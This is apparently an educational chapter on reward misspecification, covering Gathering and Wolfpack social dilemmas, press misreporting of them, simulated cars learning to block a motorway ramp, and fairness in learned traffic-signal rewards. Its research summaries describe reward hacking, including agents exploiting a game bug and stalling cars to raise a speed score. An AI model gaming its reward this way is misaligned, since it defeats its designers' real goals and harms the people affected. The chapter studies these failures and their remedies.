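In Gathering, greed (T > R) is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples, and fear (P > S) is the fear that the rival will do the same. The researchers built a separate table for each combination of apple scarcity and removal time. Some combinations did not produce dilemmas, but most of the dilemmas involved both motives, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas.

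An agent under attack does better by attacking too, even though fighting takes time away from collecting apples. The researchers attribute this to the way two aggressive agents usually take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival spends time out of the game without getting any time alone with the apples.

Suppose two peaceful agents collect 50 apples each. If only one attacks, it collects 80 and its victim collects 10. If both attack, they collect 30 each. An agent collects 30 more apples by attacking a peaceful rival and 20 more by attacking an aggressive one, so attacking is better for it in either case. But when both agents attack, they collect 60 apples in total instead of 100.

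Wolfpack produced a wider range of payoff tables. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, and others were Stag Hunts, where the only motive for defecting is fear. A third group were games of Chicken, where there is greed without fear, because a player does best by exploiting a cooperator but does worse under mutual defection than when exploited.

Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games, even though both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma. A researcher who looked only at the table might not expect this difference, because the table shows what each combination of policies earns but not how hard the policies are to learn.

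The tables are also limited because the researchers trained the peaceful agents where apples were plentiful, then tested their policies where apples were scarce. An agent trained under scarcity might have found a better way to share or a milder form of attack. The tables show that these peaceful and aggressive policies form a dilemma, but not that mutual attack is a Nash equilibrium when agents can choose any policy.

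### What the press reported

Each agent's reward in Gathering counted its own apples and did not compare them with its rival's, so falling behind made no difference to what it learned. Nothing in the game therefore corresponds to losing, although ScienceAlert told its readers that DeepMind turns to aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". Loukides was more accurate when he wrote that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, not out of fear or for fun.

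The researchers set how quickly apples grew back and compared agents trained under different settings. Differences in beam use appeared early in training and mostly lasted. ScienceAlert reported that the agents turned aggressive as soon as the apples began to dwindle, and HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* gave a similar account. These reports misleadingly suggest that peaceful agents changed their behaviour partway through a game.

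HuffPost UK added that agents became more aggressive as their networks became more sophisticated. That was true in Gathering, but in Wolfpack the larger networks cooperated more. ScienceAlert described Wolfpack but still wrote that only the more complex agents were aggressive. But the smaller networks in Gathering also attacked more as apples became scarcer, though less than the larger ones did. TechCentral reported both results correctly, along with the explanation about aiming.

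*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, mistakenly reverses the two results, stating that greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. It is right in its other main point, that DeepMind's system had not acquired compassion or morality and only "optimises a function".

The World Economic Forum reprinted Loukides's essay under the headline *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*. Betrayal normally means breaking trust or an agreement, and the agents had no way to establish either.

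### Was this misalignment?

Whether the agents were misaligned depends on what their designers wanted. Leibo and colleagues took what they call a descriptive view, asking what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule. They were not trying to build agents that gathered apples peacefully. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) later used the same game in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* to find out how an agent should learn when it faces different opponents.

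Nothing went wrong when judged by the descriptive aim. The agents received a reward of 1 per apple and learned behaviour that tended to earn them apples. The attacks were not goal misgeneralisation either, since they appeared in the same conditions the agents had trained in.

The answer changes if somebody wants the apples. An orchard owner who runs both agents and rewards each for its own harvest would receive 60 apples instead of 100 in the example above. Like the company that rewards each garden robot for only one lawn, she has misspecified the reward. It leaves out an externality, the apples that each agent loses when the other attacks it.

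Loukides, who thought the game taught nothing, assumed that shooting was an efficient way to win. Apples were the agents' only measure of success. When the game was a prisoner's dilemma, shooting was efficient for each agent given what the other was doing, but two agents that attacked each other ended up with fewer apples than two that did not.

His objection also leaves out what the researchers varied. We can know that agents will use a weapon when it increases their reward without knowing when it does, or that a larger network would make attacks more common in one game and cooperation more common in the other.

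*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a later version of Gathering in which the damage was greater. A flaw in the rules let two agents remove each other in the same step. Some pairs learned to keep each other permanently out of the game, so neither earned anything, and the researchers had to change the rule.

### Taking away the beam

Loukides proposed building software that cannot shoot. In the original Gathering this would probably work, because apples grow back on a fixed schedule whatever the agents do. Without the beam, an agent could still reach an apple first, but it could not keep its rival out of the game.

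The remedy fails when agents can also damage the supply of apples. A few months after the first study, some of the same researchers published *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). They put 12 agents in a larger game where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. With more than four apples close by, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing a new one at each step. With one or two nearby, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero, so an area that agents strip bare stays bare until the game ends.

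At the start of training, the agents moved at random and collected apples when they came across them, so plenty remained. As they became better at finding apples, they stripped the map of them, and the total harvest per game fell to less than half its original level. They then learned to remove each other with the beam, first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

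When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the game. The social dilemma remained because harvesting too fast also harmed other agents. Each agent got the whole benefit of an apple it picked but suffered only part of the loss from slower regrowth.

Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, no matter how many of the others used it, so everyone using it was a Nash equilibrium. Yet the group earned the most when seven agents did not use it. Much earlier in training, each additional agent that gave up the beam lowered the returns of the others.

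The same action can therefore be harmful in one game and partly useful in another. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a related apple game and notes that tagging can make the dilemma less severe by reducing the number of active players. The number of beam shots is a reasonable measure of defection in the original Gathering but would be misleading in these later games.

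Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to just one of the 12 agents. That agent learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, while the others used up most of the apples elsewhere. In another experiment, all the agents had beams and the map had walled regions. The easier it was to keep others out of a region, the more unequal the rewards became.

### Later test suites

Researchers have since built larger collections of games in which individual and collective interests conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios that place trained agents among unfamiliar partners. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) reports that the expanded version has over 50 games and 250 scenarios.

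*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Leibo co-authored, rebuilt nine environments, mostly based on Melting Pot, so that they run much faster. Gathering and Wolfpack are not included, but several of the nine are closely related to them. The researchers compared agents that each received their own reward with agents that all received a common reward, typically the group's total. The table shows the mean return in five of the environments.

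| Environment | Source of conflict | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Taking the last apples in a patch stops regrowth | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Gold pays more than iron but requires several miners | 446 | 726 |
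| Gift Refinement | Tokens increase in value only when agents give them away | 105 | 505 |

The common reward also did better in the four environments not shown. These results support the 2017 study's broader finding that agents can do badly as a group when each learns from its own reward. They also show that the finding doesn't depend on deep Q-networks, since Guo and colleagues used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

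In Clean Up, agents with individual rewards earned nothing, while agents trained with the same algorithm and a common reward earned 970. The agents were therefore able to learn to clean the river, but individual rewards gave them too little incentive to do it for others.

Coop Mining is perhaps the closest of the five to Wolfpack, because agents earn more by working together. Even so, agents rewarded individually earned much less than agents that shared a common reward. When most agents mine gold together, they tend to neglect the iron, so another agent can do well by collecting it alone. A bonus for joint work helps, but it does not guarantee cooperation if working alone is also rewarded.

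Guo and colleagues also built their payoff tables differently, taking cooperative policies from agents trained on a common reward and defecting policies from agents trained on individual rewards. Both sets of agents therefore learned in the same environment, which avoids testing peaceful policies in conditions they did not train for.

For larger groups, the researchers plot the average reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Fear means that defecting earns more reward when few others cooperate, and greed means that it earns more when many do. Most dilemmas in Gathering had both motives, but in the newer environments one usually dominates. Coins and the three Harvest games mainly show fear, and an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else does. Clean Up shows greed, because at least three agents must clean the river before any apples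 grow, and the rest can then pick apples without cleaning.

The number of defectors a group can tolerate also varies. In Harvest: Open, a single defector can ruin the harvest for everyone by taking the last apple in each patch. In Harvest: Closed, where the apples are in two separate rooms, it takes more than one. A defector that has emptied the first room must find the entrance to the second before it can do more damage.

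These comparisons concern rewards and do not test whether larger networks make agents more aggressive. An experiment with a different kind of agent gives some indirect evidence. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write programs for playing Gathering with ten agents. The models could revise each program three times after seeing how it performed.

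In one version of the experiment, a model saw only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw measures such as how equally the agents shared the apples. Models that saw the extra measures wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked, while those that saw only the average reward wrote elaborate combat rules that wasted actions. The difference in total reward was small, though. Gemini's programs earned 4.59 points per step with the extra measures and 4.58 without them, and Claude's earned 3.53 and 3.47.

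All ten agents ran the same program, and the models were optimizing the average reward, so the losses of an agent that was attacked counted fully toward that average. Independent learners like those in the 2017 study do not have this reason to avoid fighting, so the result does not contradict the earlier one.

Gathering apples peacefully may take skill to do well. A simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired earned only 1.29 points per step, less than a third of what the best programs earned. Leibo and colleagues had already noted that even peaceful agents may need to coordinate to avoid going for the same apple. If the reward favours the group, a more capable agent could use its ability to share the apples more efficiently.

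## How can a sensible-looking traffic measure teach a car to block a road?

Average speed seems a reasonable measure of how well a road is working, because people usually arrive sooner when traffic moves faster. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used this measure to train simulated cars, and some learned to stop on a motorway ramp and stay there.

### The merging experiment

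In the simulation, cars from a ramp try to join a motorway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used approximation of human driving. Each goes as fast as it can but tends to brake when it gets too close to the car in front. A learned policy controls the remaining cars. It sets each one's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

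The true reward favoured short commutes and little acceleration. The researchers replaced commute time with average speed in the proxy reward, then trained policies with neural networks of different sizes.

Policies with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge. Average speed rose because the motorway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room for merging cars. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

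The policy earned a high reward for something its designers did not want, as in the boat race, so the flaw was in the reward. The other cars followed a fixed rule and did not learn, unlike the rival agents in Gathering.

### Why stopping a car raises the average speed

In an invented example, 60 motorway cars and two ramp cars share a 1 km stretch of road. If the ramp cars merge, all 62 drive at 23 metres per second. If the policy holds the ramp cars for 300 seconds, the other 60 drive at 25 metres per second.

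| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 60 motorway cars | 23 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 23 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed** | **23 m/s** | **24.2 m/s** |
| Trip time of a motorway car | 43.5 s | 40 s |
| Trip time of a ramp car | 43.5 s | 300 s |
| **Average trip time** | **43.5 s** | **48.4 s** |

The average speed in the second column is (60 × 25 + 2 × 0)/62, measured while all the cars are on the stretch. The average trip is (60 × 40 + 2 × 300)/62. For the ramp cars, this counts only the wait, and adding their drive afterwards would make the average longer.

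The two measures conflict because a stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, however long it waits, while its trip gets longer every second. It also matters that there are few ramp cars. If the motorway speeds stayed the same, holding the ramp cars would raise the average speed if there were five or fewer, but lower it if there were six.

Making ramp cars wait briefly might be worthwhile. The motorway cars save about 3.5 seconds each, or 209 seconds in total, so each ramp car could lose up to 104 seconds before the average trip became longer. But the average-speed measure doesn't reward the policy for ending the wait at that point.

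### Wrong concept, wrong weights, wrong scope

The traffic tasks include all three kinds of reward misspecification that the garden robot illustrated.

The merging case is an *ontological* error, or wrong concept, because average speed stands in for commute time as a description of congestion.

Two other traffic proxies were cases of *misweighting*. One penalized lane changes too little, and the other did the same for acceleration, which matters to a city that wants low carbon emissions as well as short commutes.

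The *scope* error was measuring speed only near the merge. Similarly, a city that monitors speed only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

The researchers tested nine proxies in four environments: traffic, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic in which the policy sets social-distancing rules, a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the policy's behaviour changed suddenly.

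| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
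| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, and in four of those five the change was sudden.

In the last Riverraid case, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, but judged it by the game's score. Larger networks shot less often, but they flew better and survived much longer, so they collected more points for passing checkpoints. Although the proxy didn't match the score, improving at it also improved the score. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

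In the other Riverraid case, larger networks caused no problem, but as training continued, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### Sudden changes as networks grow

Pan and colleagues call the sudden changes *phase transitions*, by analogy with physics. In the merging task, a developer who tested only small networks would see cars merge properly. Those results would give little warning that a larger network would block the ramp.

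Stopping a car is easy, but the small networks did not learn to do it, possibly because slowing a car without stopping it doesn't raise the average speed. A ramp car that merges slowly loses speed and also holds up the cars behind it, so the policy may have to stop the car completely before the average improves.

Factors other than network size also mattered. In another traffic test, the researchers rounded the policy's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the policy better information, and the true reward again fell slightly.

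Larger networks do not always make a flawed reward more dangerous, as four of the proxies in the table show. The results also come from small networks, each trained for one task. Later studies of the merging task have focused on preventing the blocking.

### Why a positive correlation is not enough

A proxy can lead to reward hacking even when it correlates positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both very early in training and when the policy achieved its highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive in most cases, including several where the true reward fell, and negative only for merging with the speed proxy. Pairs with a very high correlation did not show reward hacking, so the measure is still informative.

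A correlation describes only the behaviour in the data used to calculate it. If no driver in the data parks on the ramp, the data cannot show how parking there affects commute times. But training searches for whatever behaviour earns the highest proxy reward, including behaviour the data do not cover.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied the same merging task and found a clear positive correlation between average speed and the commute-time reward. They measured it under a policy that imitates human driving, and among drivers who merge normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They also compared the rewards moment by moment instead of over whole runs. For both reasons, their finding need not contradict the earlier result.

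They used this to define what makes a reasonable proxy. First one chooses a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. If R is the true reward and P the proxy, their correlation is

r = average of [(P − P̄)/σ_P] × [(R − R̄)/σ_R]

where the average covers the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, P̄ and R̄ are the mean rewards there, and σ_P and σ_R are their standard deviations. P counts as a correlated proxy if r is greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

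The definition excludes rewards that were never plausible stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets the threshold for failure at the base policy's performance, because designers whose new policy does worse than that would have done better to keep the base policy. However, a policy can fall far short of the best possible result without counting as reward hacking, and whether it counts depends on which base policy the designers choose.

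### Keeping the policy close to ordinary driving

The definition suggests a remedy. If the proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, training can penalise the policy for leaving them. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by maximising

proxy reward − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the policy's mix of situations and actions differs from that of the base policy. In theory, λ should be σ_P√(1 − r²), so a proxy with a weaker correlation needs a stronger penalty.

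Suppose that when humans drive, a car stands still on the ramp for one moment in 10,000. The new policy's √χ² is only 0.01 if it doubles this to two in 10,000, but about 50 if it leaves a car there half the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves, provided that the policy never enters situations the base policy never reaches:

improvement in R ≥ (1/r) × [improvement in P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

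Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. With r at 0.5 and √χ² at 50, the formula guarantees a benefit only if the proxy rises by more than 43 standard deviations. Blocking the ramp is therefore very unlikely to pass this test, but perhaps no better policy would pass it either.

The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, from five training runs on the merging task. Figures closer to zero are better. For each penalty, the table shows the result at the best strength tested.

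| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving (base policy) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on the choice of action in each situation | −1.29 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on the mix of situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did about 25 times worse than a model that imitates human drivers. With either penalty, it did better than that model, even though it was still trained on average speed.

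The action penalty resembles one that developers already use when training language models on human feedback. It can miss how small changes in behavior add up to a very different situation. For example, a car that is slightly more likely to brake at each moment may eventually come to a standstill. This weakness made little difference in traffic, but in the epidemic and diabetes tasks the action penalty failed to improve on the base policy.

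The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At half the best value, the median result in traffic was still good, but the runs varied so much that at least one must have performed very badly. At a quarter of the best value, the median fell to −54, almost as bad as with no penalty.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) pointed out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues had used the true reward to select the best penalty. Designers who need a proxy because they cannot measure the true reward could not choose a penalty this way.

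Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method still let policies enter situations the base policy never reached, where the guarantee does not apply. The method uses a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network was undertrained. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

Their own method assumes that the true reward could be any reward with a given correlation to the proxy. At each stage, it finds the one under which the current policy performs worst, then improves the policy against that reward. They chose the assumed correlation, 0.3 for traffic, without using the true reward.

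To test the result, the researchers sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. In traffic, their method earned a higher average reward than the earlier one, with less variation, over a wide range of levels. It was only competitive on the actual true reward, so its main benefit is protection against bad cases. The differences between methods shrank as the correlation weakened.

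In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tried to correct the proxy itself. A judge compares two runs, one from a policy trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy, and picks the better one. If the judge prefers the run with the lower proxy reward, the method learns a correction that mainly lowers the other run's reward. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

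For the merging task, a judge would compare a run where cars merge with one where they wait on the ramp. If the judge prefers the first, the reward for waiting should fall without anyone writing a new formula. This could suit people who recognise bad traffic but don't know how to design rewards.

Of the four tasks, this method had its weakest results on traffic. The method was more stable than the alternatives and performed at least as well by the end, but it did not beat all of them by a statistically significant margin. After two corrections, it did no better than learning a reward from scratch. The judge was a program that generated its preferences from the true reward, with some randomness, so the experiment does not show how well human judges would do.

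Designers can also rewrite the reward by hand. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes a merging reward that averages the speeds on the motorway and the ramp separately, and penalises time that cars spend below a minimum speed. In the example above, the two averages add up to 46 if the ramp cars merge (23 + 23) and 25 if they wait (25 + 0). With equal weights, blocking the ramp therefore earns a lower reward than letting the cars merge, even before the low-speed penalty.

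*Z-Merge* (2025) uses a "deadlock" penalty, which grows as a car approaches the end of the acceleration lane, to discourage cars from stopping there. Such penalties address failures that designers already know about, and each one adds a weight that someone has to choose. Agents can also find exploits that a penalty does not cover, as the hide-and-seek experiments showed.

### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

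Pan and colleagues also asked whether software could spot a harmful policy before anyone used it. They gave each detector a trusted policy that performed acceptably but not optimally. Every ten steps in the traffic simulation, the detector compared the actions the trusted policy and the unknown policy were likely to take in the same situation. It combined the differences into a single score, and a high score meant the unknown policy was suspicious.

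The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The three detectors in the table use the average or the range of either Jensen-Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, two standard measures of difference.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
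|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, speed replaces commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

On the speed proxy, two of the three detectors did little better than guessing. The sample was also small, with seven bad policies and 16 acceptable ones. That makes 112 possible pairs, so 52.7% means ranking 59 pairs correctly and 71.4% means ranking 80 correctly. The researchers left out policies that were hard to classify, which probably made the task easier.

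No detector was best in every case. The range of Hellinger distances worked best for the speed proxy but worst when the scope was wrong, so someone with a new task would not know which detector to trust. A more basic problem is that a policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use has the same weakness, since it discourages useful departures from ordinary driving.

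Checking behaviour directly can be more informative. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model raised its speed score by making most of the cars it steered stall. The researchers caught this by counting cars that moved less than 0.1 metres per step and comparing the cars' speeds with those in recorded traffic. The same count would flag a car parked on a ramp, but only if someone had thought to check for stalled cars.

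### What the simulation leaves out

The experiments don't show how often this happens on real roads. Pan and colleagues built the nine proxies to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often engineers make such mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is reasonable when testing a remedy, but it makes the failure more common than it might otherwise be.

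The simulated drivers are also simpler than real ones. The Intelligent Driver Model describes how people follow the car in front, but a passenger stuck on a ramp might take the wheel or call the operator. Such reactions could end the blockage sooner or cause problems the model does not include.

Finally, the researchers decided what the true reward was. In the diabetes task, Pan and colleagues took the perspective of a patient with little money, so they treated the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the average speed of all vehicles as the true reward in a traffic task, although the same measure is the faulty proxy in the merging experiment.

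Average commute time is also open to dispute. In the worked example, if 200 motorway cars instead of 60 passed during the 300 seconds, their combined time savings would outweigh the delay to the two ramp cars. The average trip would be shorter with the ramp blocked, at about 42.6 seconds. Before a city could say what the true reward is, it would have to decide whether it is fair to make two people wait five minutes so that 200 others can each save 3.5 seconds.

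## What do traffic signals learn from the rewards they are given?

Traffic signals make some people wait so that others can move. When researchers use reinforcement learning to control a signal, the reward determines whose waiting the signal is trained to reduce.

### How a learning signal works

A *phase* is a set of movements that have a green light at the same time, such as all traffic going north and south. Conventional signals change phase on a timetable or by rules that engineers write. A learning controller is an agent that observes the traffic and chooses the next phase.

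*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) simulates a crossroads with two phases. Every five seconds, the controller gives a green light to either the north–south road or the east–west road. If it switches, the simulator inserts two seconds of yellow. Its inputs are the current phase, whether the green has lasted the minimum five seconds, and each lane's density and queue length. The controller is a deep Q-network, like the agents in Gathering.

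Designers usually build the reward from one or more of four measures.

| Reward | Increases when | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Fewer vehicles are waiting | How long each one has waited |
| Waiting time | Vehicles spend less time stopped | How the waiting is shared among drivers |
| Throughput | More vehicles pass through | Vehicles that are still waiting |
| Pressure | Queues entering the junction are shorter compared with those on the roads leaving it | How long each vehicle has waited |

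All four rewards count vehicles, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver. Pedestrians do not count unless the designers add them.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies that trained signals at several junctions rather than one. It reports that 11 based the reward on queue length alone, although its table lists 12, and that five combined queue length with waiting time. Only two of the 44 also counted travellers such as pedestrians. One of those two penalised the number of people delayed, whether in cars, on public transport or on foot. The review introduces the paper's own controller, which uses a similar reward.

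Some of the 44 studies combined as many as six measures in the reward. Such a reward omits less of what the designers care about, but they have to choose more weights and could get any of them wrong.

### How a throughput reward starves a side street

Suppose a main road crosses a side street, and 30 cars a minute pass from either road when it has a green light and a queue. The main road is saturated, meaning it always has a queue. If its light stays green for two minutes, 60 cars pass.

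The controller could instead give the side street eight seconds of green. Switching the lights and switching them back takes another ten seconds, during which nobody moves. That leaves the main road with 102 seconds of green, in which 51 cars get through, while four get through from the side street.

| | Main road | Side street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road stays green | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Side street gets 8 seconds | 51 | 4 | 55 |

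When keeping the main road green lets five more cars through every two minutes than switching to the side street would, a controller rewarded for throughput keeps it green. The reward doesn't depend on how long drivers in the side street have waited, so the controller never gives them a green light.

A penalty on the total queue gives the same answer here. If the lights do not affect how many cars arrive, passing five fewer cars leaves five more in the queues.

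Whether a throughput reward favours serving the side street depends on how busy the main road is. Suppose the main road starts with no queue and 27 cars arrive on it each minute. Keeping its light green lets only 54 cars through in two minutes, while serving the side street still lets 55 through, so serving it earns more reward. With 28 cars a minute, permanent green lets 56 through and again earns more. A controller might therefore seem fair in moderate traffic but never give the side street a green light at rush hour.

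Designers can change this by penalising the longest wait. Let the reward for each two-minute period be

cars passed − p × longest wait in seconds

where p is the weight of the penalty, and the controller measures the wait at the end of the period. Suppose that the longest remaining wait is 60 seconds if the controller serves the side street, and W seconds if it does not. Serving the side street earns more when

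55 − 60p > 60 − pW, or W > 60 + 5/p.

The choice reverses once W exceeds 160 seconds if p is 0.05, or 560 seconds if p is 0.01. The loss from serving the side street is always five cars, but the penalty for not serving it grows every second, so any positive p eventually reverses the choice. Choosing p means deciding how much delay to other people justifies ending one driver's wait.

### What happens when researchers change the reward

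Mundane and colleagues trained the same network with four rewards at their crossroads. They also tested two fixed rules: "longest queue first", which gives green to the longest queue, and "max pressure", which also accounts for queues on the roads leaving the junction. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

| Reward or rule | Waiting time | Queue (vehicles) | Throughput (vehicles) | Travel time | CO₂ |
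|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 320.1 s | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 s | 28.4 kg |
| Queue length | 9.3 s | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 s | 16.8 kg |
| Change in waiting time | 4.4 s | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 s | 16.2 kg |
| Momentum | 16.7 s | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 s | 14.3 kg |
| Max pressure (rule) | 323.6 s | 58.1 | 348 | 26.5 s | 22.4 kg |
| Longest queue first (rule) | 314.1 s | 64.4 | 323 | 35.7 s | 24.5 kg |

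The controller trained to minimise waiting time produced far more waiting than the other three learned controllers. It did badly on its own reward, so the problem was that training failed to find a good policy, not reward hacking. The reward based on the *change* in waiting time worked much better, perhaps because it shows straight away whether an action helped. A controller that receives a large penalty at every step, whatever it does, gets less useful information about its latest choice.

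The waiting-time controller also had the shortest average travel time, 22.6 seconds, although it let through only slightly more than half as many vehicles as the best controller. This is probably because the average includes only finished trips. If so, a car stuck in a queue for the whole simulation does not raise the average, and a city that judged its signals by this measure could choose the worst of the four learned controllers.

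The momentum reward, which the researchers proposed, is the average of speed times mass over the vehicles near the junction. In the main experiment, every vehicle had the same mass, so the reward amounted to average speed. In the merging experiment, cars rewarded for average speed learned to block a motorway ramp. At the junction, the momentum reward led to the highest throughput and the lowest emissions, but also to nearly four times as much waiting as the reward based on changes in waiting time. Waiting times under the momentum reward varied widely between random seeds. The study does not report the longest wait on either road, so it does not show whether a minority of drivers waited much longer than the rest.

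In a further test with mixed traffic, the researchers used realistic masses, so a 12,000 kg bus counted as much as eight cars. That might suit a city that wants to help bus passengers. But an 8,000 kg lorry carrying only its driver counted as more than five cars, and a 200 kg motorcycle as less than a seventh of one. The momentum reward again had the highest throughput, with 519 vehicles against 455 for the reward based on the change in waiting time. Those results came from a single seed and varied a lot, so the difference may not be reliable.

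### Measuring the longest wait

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs. It measured starvation as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach was more than 60 seconds. The agents were robot vehicles that decided whether to stop or go at junctions without signals, but a selfish agent there can starve a minor road just as a signal can.

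With ordinary signals and no robot vehicles, at least one approach was starved for the entire 500-second measurement. Yet the average wait across all vehicles was only 7.09 seconds, because most of them hardly stopped.

The researchers rewarded each robot vehicle for clearing its own queue and applied a fairness penalty when the queues on the eight approaches differed in length. When 90% of vehicles were robots, the longest starvation was 140 seconds, compared with 375 seconds under an earlier learned method that had no fairness penalty. When 40% were robots, it was 243 seconds, compared with 437. Average waits also fell. The new method also penalised risky movements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fairness penalty.

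Equal queues do not guarantee short waits. A car that has waited ten minutes still counts as a queue of one, and eight queues of equal length incur no penalty, however long they are.

Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoR*, built the longest individual wait into the reward itself. They simulated signals on a 750-metre street through a university campus, with about 2,200 pedestrians and 200 vehicles an hour. For vehicles and pedestrians separately, the controller's penalty starts from

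Q = longest wait × total number waiting.

The researchers compared this basic penalty with two that penalize large values of Q more heavily, one increasing linearly and the other exponentially. The table shows how much each reduced waiting compared with the basic penalty, averaged over ten runs with the same crosswalks.

| | Linear penalty | Exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total wait, vehicles | 50.3% | 54.6% |
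| Total wait, pedestrians | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Longest wait, vehicles | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| Longest wait, pedestrians | 1.0% | 17.8% |

Suppose four people are waiting and the longest wait rises from 30 to 60 seconds. Q doubles from 120 to 240, but an exponential penalty of e^(0.01Q) more than triples, from 3.3 to 11.0. The controller therefore gains more by ending one very long wait than by taking the same number of seconds off a short one.

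On the campus street, total waiting fell along with the longest waits, so the controller did not have to sacrifice efficiency for fairness, unlike in the side-street example. One difference is that the campus street carries only three or four vehicles a minute, far fewer than the 30 that a green approach can discharge in the example, which leaves plenty of spare green time for people who have waited a long time. The campus results do not show how much the same penalty would reduce efficiency at a saturated junction.

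### How one signal can flood the next

When a signal clears its own queue, the cars often go to the next signal. If the block between the two junctions is already full, they may stop in the middle of the first junction and block the road crossing it. Traffic engineers call this *spillback*.

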